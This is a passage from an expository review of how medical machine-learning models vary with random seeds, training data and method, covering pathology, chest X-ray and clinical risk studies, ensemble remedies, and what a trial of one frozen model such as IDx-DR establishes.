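
Miller and colleagues use a simplified case to explain the usual pattern. Suppose a linear model separates two classes whose inputs follow bell curves, and the shift rescales the data and also moves the classes in some new direction. Write *A* for ordinary accuracy, *A*′ for accuracy after the shift, and Φ⁻¹ for the function that turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations (0 for 50%, 1.64 for 95%). Then

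Φ⁻¹(*A*′) = *k* Φ⁻¹(*A*) + *b c*

Here *k* and *b* describe the shift and are the same for every model. Only *c* depends on the model. It is the cosine of the angle between the model's weights and the direction of the shift, so it measures how much the model relies on whatever has changed.

If the direction is random, *c* is typically about 0.01 with 10,000 inputs, and the second term has little effect. With *k* = 0.6, every model at 95% would then fall to about 84%. For those models to range from 50% to 95% instead, the second term would have to vary by about 1.6 between models. That would require a shift in something that some models use much more than others. Staining is plausible, since Koh and colleagues cite earlier work identifying it as the main difference between hospitals in this kind of data. But real networks aren't linear, and the formula doesn't establish what causes the spread.

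### How much of the spread comes from the seed

Miller and colleagues varied both the network design and the seed, so the range from 50% to 95% reflects both. They separated the two effects by training each model ten times and averaging the ten accuracies. R² barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. If the seed had caused all the scatter, averaging would have cut its variance tenfold and raised R² to about 0.87. Most of the scatter in this comparison therefore came from differences between designs that persisted across seeds. The variation among Koh and colleagues' ten runs, which differed only in the seed, shows that the seed also matters.

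R² for the ten-run averages also depended on when training stopped. It was 0.77 when Miller and colleagues stopped at the best score on held-out patches from the training hospitals, but 0.46 when they stopped at the best score on the validation hospital. Koh and colleagues had preferred to use the validation hospital because it gave better results in the test hospital. Stopping by the training hospitals' scores may therefore make a model's performance in other hospitals more predictable without improving it.

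Stain augmentation, in which Miller and colleagues randomly changed the colours of the training patches to imitate differences between hospitals, had a larger effect. Average accuracy in the test hospital rose considerably, and R² increased to 0.77 for single runs. Averaging over ten seeds raised R² to 0.95, close to the 0.97 expected if all the remaining scatter came from the seed. Augmentation seems to have removed most of the differences between designs and left a smaller, mainly random difference between runs, which still affects a developer who trains only one model. All the augmented models had fairly high ordinary accuracy, so the high R² might not hold for weaker ones.

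Teney and colleagues found more variation while retraining far less of the model. They froze one of Koh and colleagues' trained networks and fitted only a new linear classifier to its output. With ordinary training, changing the seed had almost no effect, as expected for a linear final layer. Accuracy in the test hospital was 68.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points.

They then trained 12 classifiers together, using the penalties described earlier to force them to rely on different features. The accuracies spread widely above and below the original figure. The best classifier in each set averaged 81.6%, about 13 points more than ordinary training achieved with the same frozen network. The network had already extracted features that work in the test hospital, but an ordinary classifier made little use of them.

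Finding the best classifier for the test hospital required labelled patches from that hospital, because the classifiers that did best there were typically not the ones that did best in the validation hospital, and accuracy in the training hospitals did not predict accuracy in either. Teney and colleagues report that 1% of the test patches, fewer than 1,000, would be enough, because accuracy on that sample had a correlation of 0.999 with accuracy on the full test set. But the sample came from the same ten slides as the rest of the test set, so the correlation shows only that a few patches can represent those slides. The chosen classifier might not be the best on new slides from the same hospital.

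Teney and colleagues also report results for other training methods. Domain-adversarial training, which reduced the spread between retinal models on unseen cameras, averaged 68.4% here with a spread of 9.2 points, which was no improvement on the original baseline. Noisy Student, which trains a model partly on labels assigned by an earlier model, averaged 86.7% with a spread of only 1.7 points, so a large spread is not inevitable on this dataset.

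### What makes this dataset unusual

Several features of Camelyon17-WILDS probably make the spread larger than a hospital would see with a well-designed commercial system. Koh and colleagues chose the most distinctive hospital for the test. To compare general training methods, their main ranking also excludes colour augmentation and pretrained networks, both of which a developer of pathology software could use. The benchmark scores single patches, while a diagnosis depends on whole slides. Errors on scattered patches might cancel out over a slide, but a model that handles a hospital's stain poorly could get most of a slide wrong.

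The held-out test is also unusually easy because its patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches overlap by two-thirds of their width. A model can therefore score well partly by learning peculiarities of those slides that don't help on others. Retinal researchers avoid this problem by keeping all of a patient's images in the same set.

Miller and colleagues studied a collection of wildlife photographs. In an early version, photographs from the same burst could appear in both the training and held-out sets. Fine-tuned models had nearly equal held-out accuracy but differed widely on photographs from new cameras. When the held-out photographs came from different dates than the training photographs, held-out accuracy predicted accuracy on new cameras much better. Tissue models that seem equally accurate might likewise show some differences if they were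 tested on new patients from the training hospitals.

Having only ten slides from the test hospital may also exaggerate how much the models would differ over all of that hospital's patients. If the 85,054 test patches were independent, chance would shift the difference between two equally good models by only about 0.2 percentage points. But a model that misreads one patch will tend to misread similar ones beside it. Miller and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly altering a few photographs of aeroplanes and cats to build test sets of 10,000 images. With only one or two originals per class, models with similar ordinary accuracy scored very differently on the shifted test, and the differences shrank as the number of originals grew. Repetition in the training set had much less effect.

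Results on the other WILDS datasets are a further reason not to generalise from Camelyon17-WILDS. Koh and colleagues left out two datasets whose shifted scores come from small subgroups and so vary more anyway. Across the rest, they found an average standard deviation between runs of 2.6 points under shift and 2.0 on ordinary tests. They suggest that training on several sources and choosing models on a separate, shifted validation set may have limited the variation. Camelyon17-WILDS has both, yet its models still varied widely. Its results show that retrained models can differ greatly in a new hospital, but one test hospital with ten slides can't establish how common this is.

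### Pretrained and vision-language models

Pretraining on ImageNet did not make results more consistent in Miller and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy in the test hospital still varied greatly, and its R² with ordinary accuracy was 0.05 for single runs and 0.14 after averaging over ten seeds. The low R² alone would be weak evidence, because R² can also be low when models have similar ordinary accuracy.

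Networks pretrained on medical images could behave differently. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and classify a new image by comparing it with written descriptions. Two of them, PLIP and QuiltNet, were pretrained on pathology images. The study adapted each model to PanNuke, a collection covering many cancers, using 16 images per class. It adjusted only the numbers that represent the description and kept the network fixed. It then tested the models on PanNuke and two other collections, DigestPath and Kather. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

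| Model adapted to PanNuke | PanNuke | DigestPath | Kather |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLIP | 78.6 | 65.2 | 40.5 |
| PLIP with temperature scaling | 79.4 | 65.0 | 51.5 |
| QuiltNet | 78.9 | 47.4 | 45.5 |
| QuiltNet with temperature scaling | 78.1 | 31.4 | 47.8 |

PLIP and QuiltNet were nearly equal on PanNuke, but PLIP was 18 points better on DigestPath and QuiltNet was 5 points better on Kather. This is underspecification in the choice of pretrained network. Both models scored far higher when adapted to the collection being tested, with PLIP, for example, reaching 90.7% on DigestPath. DigestPath and Kather cover cancers of the digestive system, so the shift involves different organs as well as different laboratories.

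The rows with temperature scaling suggest that results vary between training runs. This method divides all of a model's raw scores by the same number, which changes its confidence but not its top-ranked answer, so accuracy should stay the same. Yet between the rows with and without it, QuiltNet's accuracy on DigestPath differs by 16 points and PLIP's on Kather by 11. The rows probably come from separate training runs. If so, these models can vary greatly from run to run in a new setting, even though their networks are frozen. This evidence is indirect, and the published tables may contain copying errors, because some of the secondary calibration figures are identical for unrelated datasets.

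Sharifdeen and colleagues measured how the seed affects calibration on retinal photographs. They used the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. Across three seeds, its standard deviation ranged from 0.25 percentage points for BioMedCLIP to 2.49 for MedCLIP. Both networks were pretrained on medical data, so medical pretraining does not by itself make calibration stable. These figures can't be applied to tissue slides from a new hospital, where calibration error can be much higher. QuiltNet's calibration error on DigestPath was 5.3 percentage points when the model was adapted to that collection and 41.3 when it was adapted to PanNuke.

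### A stable average can hide an unstable hospital

Foundation models for pathology can look very stable across seeds when researchers combine many tests into one score. *Nanopath* (2026) describes a public project for training small models of this kind in about an hour on a single graphics processor. The researchers trained two versions with three pretraining seeds each and kept the later tests fixed. On an overall score from 0 to 1, the first version averaged 0.619 (standard deviation 0.0023) and the second averaged 0.646 (standard deviation 0.0004). They now treat a gain of at least 0.004 as a reliable improvement.

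This is a sensible rule for comparing training methods, but it is little help in judging performance at any one hospital. The overall score combines 12 classification datasets with tests of segmentation, disease progression, mutations, survival and robustness. The 12 datasets make up 30% of the score, so the patches from WILDS, which are one of them, have a weight of 2.5%. If a new seed changed the WILDS result by 6.4 points, the standard deviation in the original baseline, the overall score would change by only 0.0016, which is less than the first version's standard deviation. The second version's smaller standard deviation doesn't rule out such a change either, because it comes from only three runs and the true value could be as high as 0.0028.

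Averaging had the same effect in the project's check on untrained networks. Across ten networks with random weights, the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.0028, compared with 0.0071 for robustness, 0.0076 for survival and 0.0085 for disease progression. The robustness test is the most relevant to a change of hospital. It checks whether a network's representations of the same kind of tissue from different hospitals are more alike than its representations of different kinds of tissue from the same hospital.

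Researchers could test the effect of the pretraining seed directly with the six trained Nanopath networks. They could fit the same simple classifier to each network's output on data from the three training hospitals of Camelyon17-WILDS, then compare the six accuracies on data from the fifth hospital.

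## One patient, different predictions

Retraining a model with a new seed can change its prediction for a patient, even when the patient's data are unaltered and come from the same source as the training data. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) showed this early on with chest X-rays in *Individual predictions matter*. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it 50 times to recognise 14 findings, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. The runs had the same starting weights, images and settings, and differed only in the order of the training images.

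They then tested the models on 22,433 held-out X-rays. For each X-ray and finding, they divided the standard deviation of the 50 predicted risks by their average, a ratio called the coefficient of variation. It averaged 0.543, so a predicted risk of 10% would typically have a standard deviation of about five percentage points. The highest of the 50 predictions was typically about 12 times the lowest. One patient's risk of pneumonia ranked at the 48th percentile of all test predictions with one model and at the 95th with another.

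These figures probably make the problem look larger than it would be in a clinic. The average predicted risk of pneumonia was only 1.2%, and a change from 0.1% to 1% is tenfold but would rarely affect treatment. The highest and lowest of 50 predictions also differ far more than two predictions picked at random typically do. Zech and colleagues didn't apply a decision threshold, so we can't tell from their results how many patients would have received different care.

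### Why the AUC hardly moves

The AUC varied much less between models than the individual predictions did. For pneumonia, the AUC averaged 0.760, and about 95% of the models had AUCs within a range of 0.023. For fluid around the lungs, the range was 0.004.

The small example used earlier to define the AUC shows how this can happen. The model gave two diseased patients risks of 80% and 40%, and three healthy patients 50%, 20% and 10%, for an AUC of 0.83. Suppose a retrained model swaps only the risks of the two diseased patients. Its AUC and calibration plot are the same, because both depend only on which risks went to diseased patients and which to healthy ones. But if the clinic treats everyone with a risk of 50% or above, each model misses a different diseased patient.

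In a large test set, the AUC can stay nearly the same without exact swaps. A new seed raises some patients' predicted risks and lowers others', and these changes largely cancel when the AUC averages over millions of pairs. Each patient's prediction is still no steadier than in a small test set. On a smaller test set of 792 X-rays, the AUC range for pneumonia was 0.054, more than twice as wide as on the larger one.

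### Measuring changes in rank

Some clinics use predicted risks to decide whom to help first. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, studied models that a care manager could use to choose which outpatients to contact. The models used the records of about 1.6 million Stanford patients to predict each month who would have an emergency hospital admission in the next 30 days. Separate models predicted admissions for diabetes, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The researchers trained a neural network and a logistic regression ten times for each task.

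A care manager with time for *K* patients would help the top *K* on the model's list. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues compared the top-*K* lists from different models using the Jaccard index, the number of patients on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 patients that share 80 names have an index of 80/120, or 0.67. The lists overlapped less when *K* was small, so the choice of model mattered more when the care manager could help fewer patients.

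The other measure, Kendall's τ, compares how two models order all patients. It is the share of patient pairs that the models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the models order a share (1 − τ)/2 of the pairs differently. For emergency admissions, the neural network's average τ was 0.931, so two copies disagreed on average about the order of 3.4% of pairs. For diabetes admissions it was 0.588, or about 21% of pairs. The diabetes models had only 701 admissions to learn from, among about five million monthly predictions.

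Much of this reshuffling was among patients too low on the list to be called. When the researchers gave more weight to patients near the top, τ for the diabetes network rose to 0.831. Logistic regression ranked patients more consistently than the neural network on three of the four tasks, all except lung disease.

### Interval width and flip rate

When a decision depends on a threshold, a patient's rank matters less than whether their predicted risk is above or below it. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume define one measure of instability for the predicted risk and another for the decision.

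The interval width is the size of the range that contains the middle 95% of a patient's predictions across the retrained models. If 2.5% of the models predict a risk below 12% and another 2.5% predict a risk above 30%, the width is 0.18.

The flip rate is the share of all pairs of models that give the patient different yes-or-no results. If *a* of *B* models put the patient at or above the threshold, then

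flip rate = 2*a*(*B* − *a*) / (*B*(*B* − 1))

Suppose 90 of 100 models would refer a patient and 10 would not. Then 90 × 10 = 900 of the 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs of models disagree, so the flip rate is 0.18. An even split gives 2,500/4,950, or 0.51, which is the highest possible value with 100 models. A flip rate near 0.5 therefore means that a randomly chosen model is about as likely to refer the patient as not.

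A patient can have a wide prediction interval and a low flip rate. Miller and Blume retrained models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using a decision threshold of about 7%. The neural network's predictions varied most for high-risk patients. If one patient's predictions run from 30% to 50%, every model in that interval puts the patient well above the threshold. Another patient's predictions might run only from 6% to 10%, an interval a fifth as wide, but this patient's treatment would depend on the seed. If the predictions follow a bell curve centred on 8%, about 16% of the models put this patient below the threshold, and the flip rate is about 0.27.

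High-risk patients may still be affected in other ways. A doctor might discuss a 30% chance of death differently from a 50% chance, and a hospital with few intensive care beds might rank patients by their predicted risk.

### How many patients a new seed affects

In a much larger 2025 study, Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image. They trained 50 copies for each combination of image type and network design, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. The table gives results for one common design, ResNet50.

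| Images | Test cases | Average error (%) | Cases on which two models disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 3,421 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Abdominal CT scans | 8,825 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Retinal cross-section scans | 1,000 | 11.7 | 5.4 |
| Chest X-rays | 500 | about 17 | 3.3 |
| Breast ultrasound | 156 | 16.1 | 10.0 |

Lockfisch and colleagues also counted the cases whose result changed with the seed. In their main comparison of four designs, the share ranged from 1.2% for blood cells with ConvNeXt to 50% for breast ultrasound with EfficientNetB2. A case counts even if only one of the 50 models disagrees, a flip rate of just 0.04, so training more models can only raise the share. Two randomly chosen EfficientNetB2 models disagreed on about 11% of the ultrasound images. This is a better estimate of how often a developer's choice between two seeds would matter.

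These models may not be equally good. Lockfisch and colleagues counted a model as equal to the best of the 50 copies if the confidence intervals for their accuracy overlapped, and all but two models passed. This check is lenient when the test set is small. With 156 ultrasound images, a model with an error of 21% would have counted as equal to one with an error of 9.6%.

McNemar's test is stricter because it takes into account that both models were tested on the same images. It uses only the images that exactly one of the two models got right and tests whether one model got significantly more of them right than the other. For the CT scans, only 12% of the ConvNeXt models were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. Comparing models with the best one tends to overstate the differences, since part of the lead of the best of 50 models on a given test set is due to luck. In 18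 of the 20 combinations, most copies were indistinguishable on the test images from the first model that the researchers trained.

Choosing the copy with the highest validation score wouldn't have avoided the problem, because validation scores predicted test scores poorly. The first model didn't stand out either, although the researchers had used its seed to choose the learning rate.

### Whether larger networks are steadier

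Lockfisch and colleagues found that copies of a larger network agreed more often on two of five image types, even though a larger network can fit the training data in more ways, which could make its copies disagree more. They compared two versions of EfficientNet, with 5.3 million and 19.5 million adjustable numbers. On the retinal scans and breast ultrasound images, the larger version was 4.4 percentage points more accurate. The share of cases on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 9.9 points for the retinal scans and 12.8 points for the ultrasound images. On the other three image types, accuracy and agreement hardly changed.

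The larger network's predictions seem to have varied less because it was more accurate. That would also explain why Miller and Blume found the opposite in a simulation, where a larger network was no more accurate than a smaller one and its predictions varied more.

Changing the model can change which patients' predictions depend on the seed, even when the number of such patients barely changes. On the CT scans, switching to the larger network moved 5.4% of cases into or out of the group on which all copies agreed, but changed the group's size by only 0.6 percentage points. A hospital that made this switch would make some patients' results less dependent on the seed and others' more dependent on it.

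### Averaging several models

The simplest remedy is to train several models and average their predictions. Zech and colleagues divided their 50 models into five groups of ten and averaged within each group, which reduced the coefficient of variation from 0.543 to 0.169. Averaging *n* independent runs divides the standard deviation by √*n*, so the expected value was almost the same, 0.543/√10 = 0.172. Halving the remaining variation would take 40 models per group.

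Lopez-Martinez and colleagues trained ten ensembles of ten networks each to predict emergency admissions. Averaging the networks' predictions raised Kendall's τ from 0.931 to 0.980, so the share of patient pairs ordered differently fell from 3.4% to 1.0%. The AUC stayed at 0.9111, so a developer who looked only at the AUC would have seen no benefit. On lists of 30 patients, the gender balance varied by about 10 percentage points, or three patients, across the ten single models, and averaging cut this to about five points. The ensembles required training and storing ten times as many models. The researchers suggest less demanding measures, such as giving rare outcomes more weight in training or lowering the learning rate gradually, but didn't test them.

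How many models are enough depends on how much variation the users can accept. Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, define a procedure as stable if two runs with different seeds rarely give the same patient very different predictions. The probability of a difference of *ε* or more has to be at most *δ*. They prove that any method whose predictions lie between 0 and 1 meets this standard if the developer averages at least *V* models, each trained with its own seed on a random part of the data, where

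*V* = (ln(2*k*/*δ*)/*ε*²) × (4*v*² + 2*ε*/3)

Here *k* is the number of patients and *v*² is the largest variance of a single model's prediction for any of them. Suppose the developer wants at most a 10% chance that one patient's predicted risk differs by 10 percentage points or more. In the worst case, *v*² is 0.25 and the formula gives 320 models. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, it gives 23. These numbers are sufficient to guarantee stability but not necessary, and Williams and Schuler expect far fewer models to be enough in practice.

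Averaging does not help a patient whose average risk is exactly at the threshold, because the smallest remaining difference can still change the decision. Averaging can also move a patient across the threshold. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. His risk was 5.1% according to a single fitted model. The average over many models fitted to resampled data was 4.7%, which would mean no biopsy. They prefer the average because it accounts for uncertainty in the model, but a difference of 0.4 points is a weak basis for either choice. They recommend reporting the uncertainty of each estimate and leaving doctors to judge whether a particular patient would want to know it.

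### Leaving cases undecided

A clinic could use several models and, instead of averaging their predictions, accept a result only when they all agree, leaving the other cases to a doctor. Lockfisch and colleagues tried this with ensembles of two, five and ten models. The ensembles' unanimous results were correct more often than the results of single models, but larger ensembles left more cases undecided.

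When all copies of a model must agree, the chance that a borderline patient is left undecided rises quickly with the number of copies. If 90% of all possible copies would give a patient the same result, two randomly chosen copies agree 82% of the time, five all agree 59% of the time, and ten all agree only 35% of the time. Even if 99% of copies would give the same result, ten copies fail to agree about one time in ten. A doctor then has to review the undecided patients, whose images are likely to be among the harder ones to read.

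When all ten models in an ensemble must agree, the seed can affect whether a patient gets an automatic result at all. For CT scans with ResNet50, two single models gave the same result in 95.9% of cases. Of the cases that one ten-model ensemble decided, a second such ensemble gave the same result in 97.5%. The second ensemble probably left most of the rest undecided, since two unanimous groups of ten would rarely contradict each other. On breast ultrasound, agreement fell from 90.0% with single models to 87.9% with ensembles, so requiring unanimity did not make every pipeline more consistent by this measure.

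Where a follow-up test is cheap and harmless, a clinic could instead refer any patient whom at least one model flags, though this would cause more false alarms. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of models that predict reoffending, similarly suggests resolving disagreements near the threshold in the person's favour.

### Seeds, samples and methods

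Recruiting different patients would also have produced a different model. Miller and Blume compared the effects of changing the patients and changing the seed in a simulation, where they knew each patient's true risk. They trained each type of model 100 times on the same patients with new seeds, and 100 times on new samples of patients. The table gives results for the larger of their two neural networks and for patients with a true risk of 40–50%, just below the decision threshold of about 53%.

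| Training cases | What changed | Interval width | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Seed | 0.137 | 0.062 |
| 500 | Sample of patients | 0.491 | 0.398 |
| 5,000 | Seed | 0.093 | 0.069 |
| 5,000 | Sample of patients | 0.154 | 0.155 |

Miller and Blume call the effect of the seed comparable to that of resampling the data. That is fair for the results with 5,000 cases, where changing the seed produced an interval 60% as wide as resampling did. But with 500 cases, the interval was only 28% as wide, and the flip rate was less than a sixth of the rate from resampling.

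Using ten times as many patients narrowed the intervals from new samples by 69%, but those from new seeds by only 32%. The flip rate from new seeds hardly changed. More data may therefore make a model steadier overall, while the seed accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation.

Logistic regression had about the same accuracy as the neural networks. With a solver that has no random steps, its predictions didn't depend on the seed. With a solver that works through the patients in random batches, the interval width was 0.083 for 500 cases and 0.105 for 5,000, even though the training problem has a single best solution, presumably because the solver only stopped near that solution. The simulation somewhat favours logistic regression because the simulated outcomes came from a logistic model. Still, when a simple method is as accurate as a neural network, its steadier predictions are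 a good reason to choose it.

Even when the effect of the seed is removed, a patient's prediction still depends on which patients were sampled to train the model. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, measured this effect in the same heart-attack data that Miller and Blume later used. They fitted a logistic regression to 40,830 patients, then repeatedly drew samples of the same size from those patients with replacement and refitted the model to each. A patient whose original risk was 20% received estimates of about 15% to 25%. When they started from only 500 patients, of whom 35 had died, the estimates for such a patient ran from about 0% to 80%. This instability was hardly visible in the AUC, which was between 0.77 and 0.82 for 95% of the refitted models.

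Averaging over seeds would not have helped here, because every copy would have learned from the same 500 patients. It could even be misleading, since ten copies might agree closely on a risk estimate that would have been much higher or lower with a different 500 patients. The main remedy is a larger sample. By the researchers' rule, this model needed at least seven deaths for each quantity it had to estimate. The small sample had about four deaths per quantity, and the full sample had about 356.

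Predictions also vary with the modelling method. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) applied five methods to the same 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. Every model used the same six predictors, and the AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.84. The decision threshold was low, at 2%, because an untreated clot can be fatal.

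For patient 195, ordinary logistic regression gave a risk of 1.1% and a neural network 1.2%, both below the 2% threshold. Ridge regression, a version of logistic regression that penalises large weights, gave 2.8%, which is above it. For patient 1142, the estimates ranged from 3% to 37%, but all were above the threshold, so the choice of method would not have changed the decision.

Some of these differences have identifiable causes. Ridge regression gave all 6,087 patients a risk above 2%, so its result for patient 195 reflects a general problem with its estimates at the low end. The neural network and ordinary logistic regression both had an AUC of 0.84 and looked well calibrated overall, yet at the 2% threshold the neural network missed about 18% of the clots and logistic regression about 2%. About 5% of the patients whom the neural network placed below 2% actually had a clot. A hospital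 that checked calibration near the threshold would have had a good reason to prefer logistic regression, but the same check often gives no reason to choose between models that differ only in their seeds.

### Uncertain patients and consistent mistakes

Defenders of these models could reply that copies disagree mainly about hard-to-diagnose patients, and that doctors disagree about them too. Zech and colleagues cite a study of radiologists at one hospital who disagreed with one another on 30% of abdominal and pelvic CT scans, and with their own earlier readings on 25%. A frozen model at least gives the same result each time it processes the same scan.

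In the study by Lockfisch and colleagues, the disagreements clustered on images that the models often got wrong. A simple example shows why error and disagreement can go together. If 70% of the copies call each patient in a group diseased, and 70% of those patients really are, then a single copy is wrong 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, either calling a healthy patient diseased or a diseased patient healthy. Two copies also disagree with each other 42% of the time.

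But a diagnosis can be uncertain without the result depending on the seed. If every copy gave these patients the same risk of 70%, a clinic with a 50% threshold would treat them all alike and be wrong 30% of the time instead of 42%. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) distinguishes confidence in a prediction from the consistency of predictions across equally good models. Decisions are most likely to flip for patients near the threshold, who are not necessarily the ones whose outcomes are hardest to predict. With a 7% threshold for death after a heart attack, these are patients with a risk of around 7%, most of whom will survive.

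Studies that compare models with people give mixed support to the reply. Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Folds*, trained networks to outline structures in MRI scans, CT scans and retinal photographs that several experts had also outlined. They compared ensembles of five models that differed only in their seeds with ensembles whose members each learned from a different 80% of the training data. Both kinds of ensemble tended to be uncertain where the experts disagreed, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7. Varying the data gave a closer match on two of the three datasets, but only by about 0.01, and varying only the seed gave better calibration on all three. Part of the match may arise because the exact edge of a structure is hard for both networks and people to place.

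Disagreement between models can match disagreement between people less closely when the task is to label a whole image. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) tested eight pretrained models on two collections of non-medical images. For 50.4% of the images in one collection and 33.5% in the other, people gave more than one label but the models all gave the same one. Disagreement between models was only slightly better than a single model's confidence at identifying the images that people found ambiguous. If medical models behave the same way, a clinic that has a doctor check only the cases on which its models disagree would miss many that a doctor would have wanted to discuss.

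Two copies of a model can also agree on a wrong answer. In the results of Lockfisch and colleagues, the chest X-ray models were wrong about 17% of the time, but two copies disagreed only about 3% of the time. Each X-ray finding is either present or absent, so whenever two copies disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If the copies are equally accurate, each is wrong alone about 1.5% of the time, and both are wrong together about 15.5% of the time. Roughly nine in ten of a model's mistakes would therefore remain after a change of seed. Averaging the copies' predictions would leave most of these mistakes in place, and an ensemble that required unanimity would often report them as settled results.

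## What a validation of one trained model establishes

If a retinal model does well in a trial with camera X, the result is evidence that this model works on camera X. It is much weaker evidence that the pipeline produces models that work on camera X, because that claim also covers models nobody has trained yet.

### The case for testing only the installed model

A clinic uses one frozen model. Testing that model on enough patients photographed with camera X provides evidence of how well it will do on the next such patient, even if other models from the same pipeline would do badly. If nine in ten training runs produced a poor model, the tenth could still be safe to install once a direct test had confirmed that it performed well.

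*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of this kind. The system, IDx-DR, detects diabetic retinopathy without a doctor's review. Its developers froze it before the trial, and ordinary staff at ten primary care sites took the photographs. An independent reading centre graded 198 participants as having more than mild disease, and the system found 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of diseased people it finds) was 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 81.8% to 91.2%. Its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears) was 90.7%. Both estimates exceeded the preset goals of 85% and 82.5%, although the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then authorised the system, partly because of these results.

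An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to less expert photography, a less selective group of patients and a stricter reference standard, which used images of a larger area of the retina. Retraining the system ten times and testing the copies on the laboratory photographs would probably not have revealed the effects of these differences.

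### What a direct test leaves open

No trial covers every condition in which a clinic will use the model, and the imaging equipment can change. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, describes a British breast-screening programme that began with the AI vendor's threshold. With that threshold, the recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, was 48.3%. Local calibration reduced it to 13.0%. The rate then rose about threefold after a software upgrade to the mammography machines, so the programme needed a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software.

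Such differences are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) documents differences in image processing, radiation dose and components across 498 British machines, as well as software changes over time. The audit did not measure how these affected any AI model.

Passing one stress test is also little evidence that a model will pass another. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues tested 50 retrained image networks on photographs altered in several ways and found no clear correlation between a network's accuracy on one type of alteration and its accuracy on another.

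Retraining a model can reveal that the data do not determine some behaviour, even before anyone has the cases to test it. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard epidemic model, in which each infected person initially infects *β* others per day and stays infectious for *D* days. Early in the outbreak, cases grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D* per day, so the early counts determine only that difference. The values *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 5 give a growth rate of 0.1, and so do *β* = 0.15 and *D* = 20. Yet at the peak, about 6% of the population is infected at once with the first pair of values and about 30% with the second. Fitting the model from several starting points shows, well before the peak, that the data do not determine how high it will be, whereas a single fit gives only one forecast.

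A result for one trained model doesn't carry over to the next version. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes an individual trained model, not its design or training method. The mammography review warns that an evaluation of version 1.7.0 of Transpara, a commercial system, does not support claims about Transpara in general. The makers of IDx-DR followed this principle by running a new preregistered study at eight primary care sites when they paired an improved system with a handheld camera (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, 2024).

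Researchers need a large sample of trained models, as well as a large sample of patients, to support a claim about a pipeline. If 29 retrained models all pass a test, a developer can be 95% confident that at least 90% of the pipeline's models would pass, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Most of the medical studies described so far trained fewer than 29 models.

A direct test of the installed model is better evidence of how it performs under the tested conditions than any amount of retraining. Retraining helps researchers decide which conditions to test and how far to trust the next version before it has been tested.

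### How many patients a test needs

The number of diseased cases needed to estimate a sensitivity *p* to within *d* either way, at 95% confidence, is approximately

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

For a sensitivity of 87% and a margin of five percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.87 × 0.13 / 0.05² = 174 diseased participants. The IDx-DR trial had 198, and its interval was slightly narrower, at about 4.7 points either way.

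In the first trial of AEYE-DS, another retinal system, 12.3% of participants had more than mild disease (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*). At that rate, researchers would have to examine about 1,400 people to find 174 cases. The table shows how the number of people needed grows if every combination of categories needs its own estimate.

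| Separate estimates for | Groups | Diseased cases | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camera | 1 | 174 | 1,400 |
| Five cameras | 5 | 870 | 7,100 |
| Five cameras, two sexes | 10 | 1,740 | 14,100 |
| Five cameras, two sexes, three age groups | 30 | 5,220 | 42,400 |

The 870 cases in the second row could be enough for a developer who needs estimates only for each camera, each sex and each age group separately. If the cases were evenly spread, each sex would have 435 and each age group 290. But the test could miss a failure that affected only older women on one camera.

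Real trials are usually smaller. AEYE-DS had a sensitivity of 93% on a desktop camera, with an interval of 83% to 97%, which implies that it found 53 of 57 diseased participants. In two trials with a handheld camera, its sensitivity was 92% and 93%, with lower limits of 79% and 80%. The results are encouraging for both cameras, but they don't rule out a substantially lower sensitivity on either.

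Sensitivity is even harder to establish for small groups. Only 12 of the 819 participants analysed in the IDx-DR trial were Asian, and perhaps three of them had the disease. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, but three cases could hardly have revealed one. With the same recruitment, a trial would need about 49,000 participants to include 174 Asian patients with the disease.

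Recruiting people at higher risk reduces the total number of participants needed. The IDx-DR trial recruited 319 participants this way, of whom 32% had the disease, compared with 19% of the other 500. The researchers then had to correct their specificity estimate for the unusual mix of patients.

### Choosing a model inflates its score

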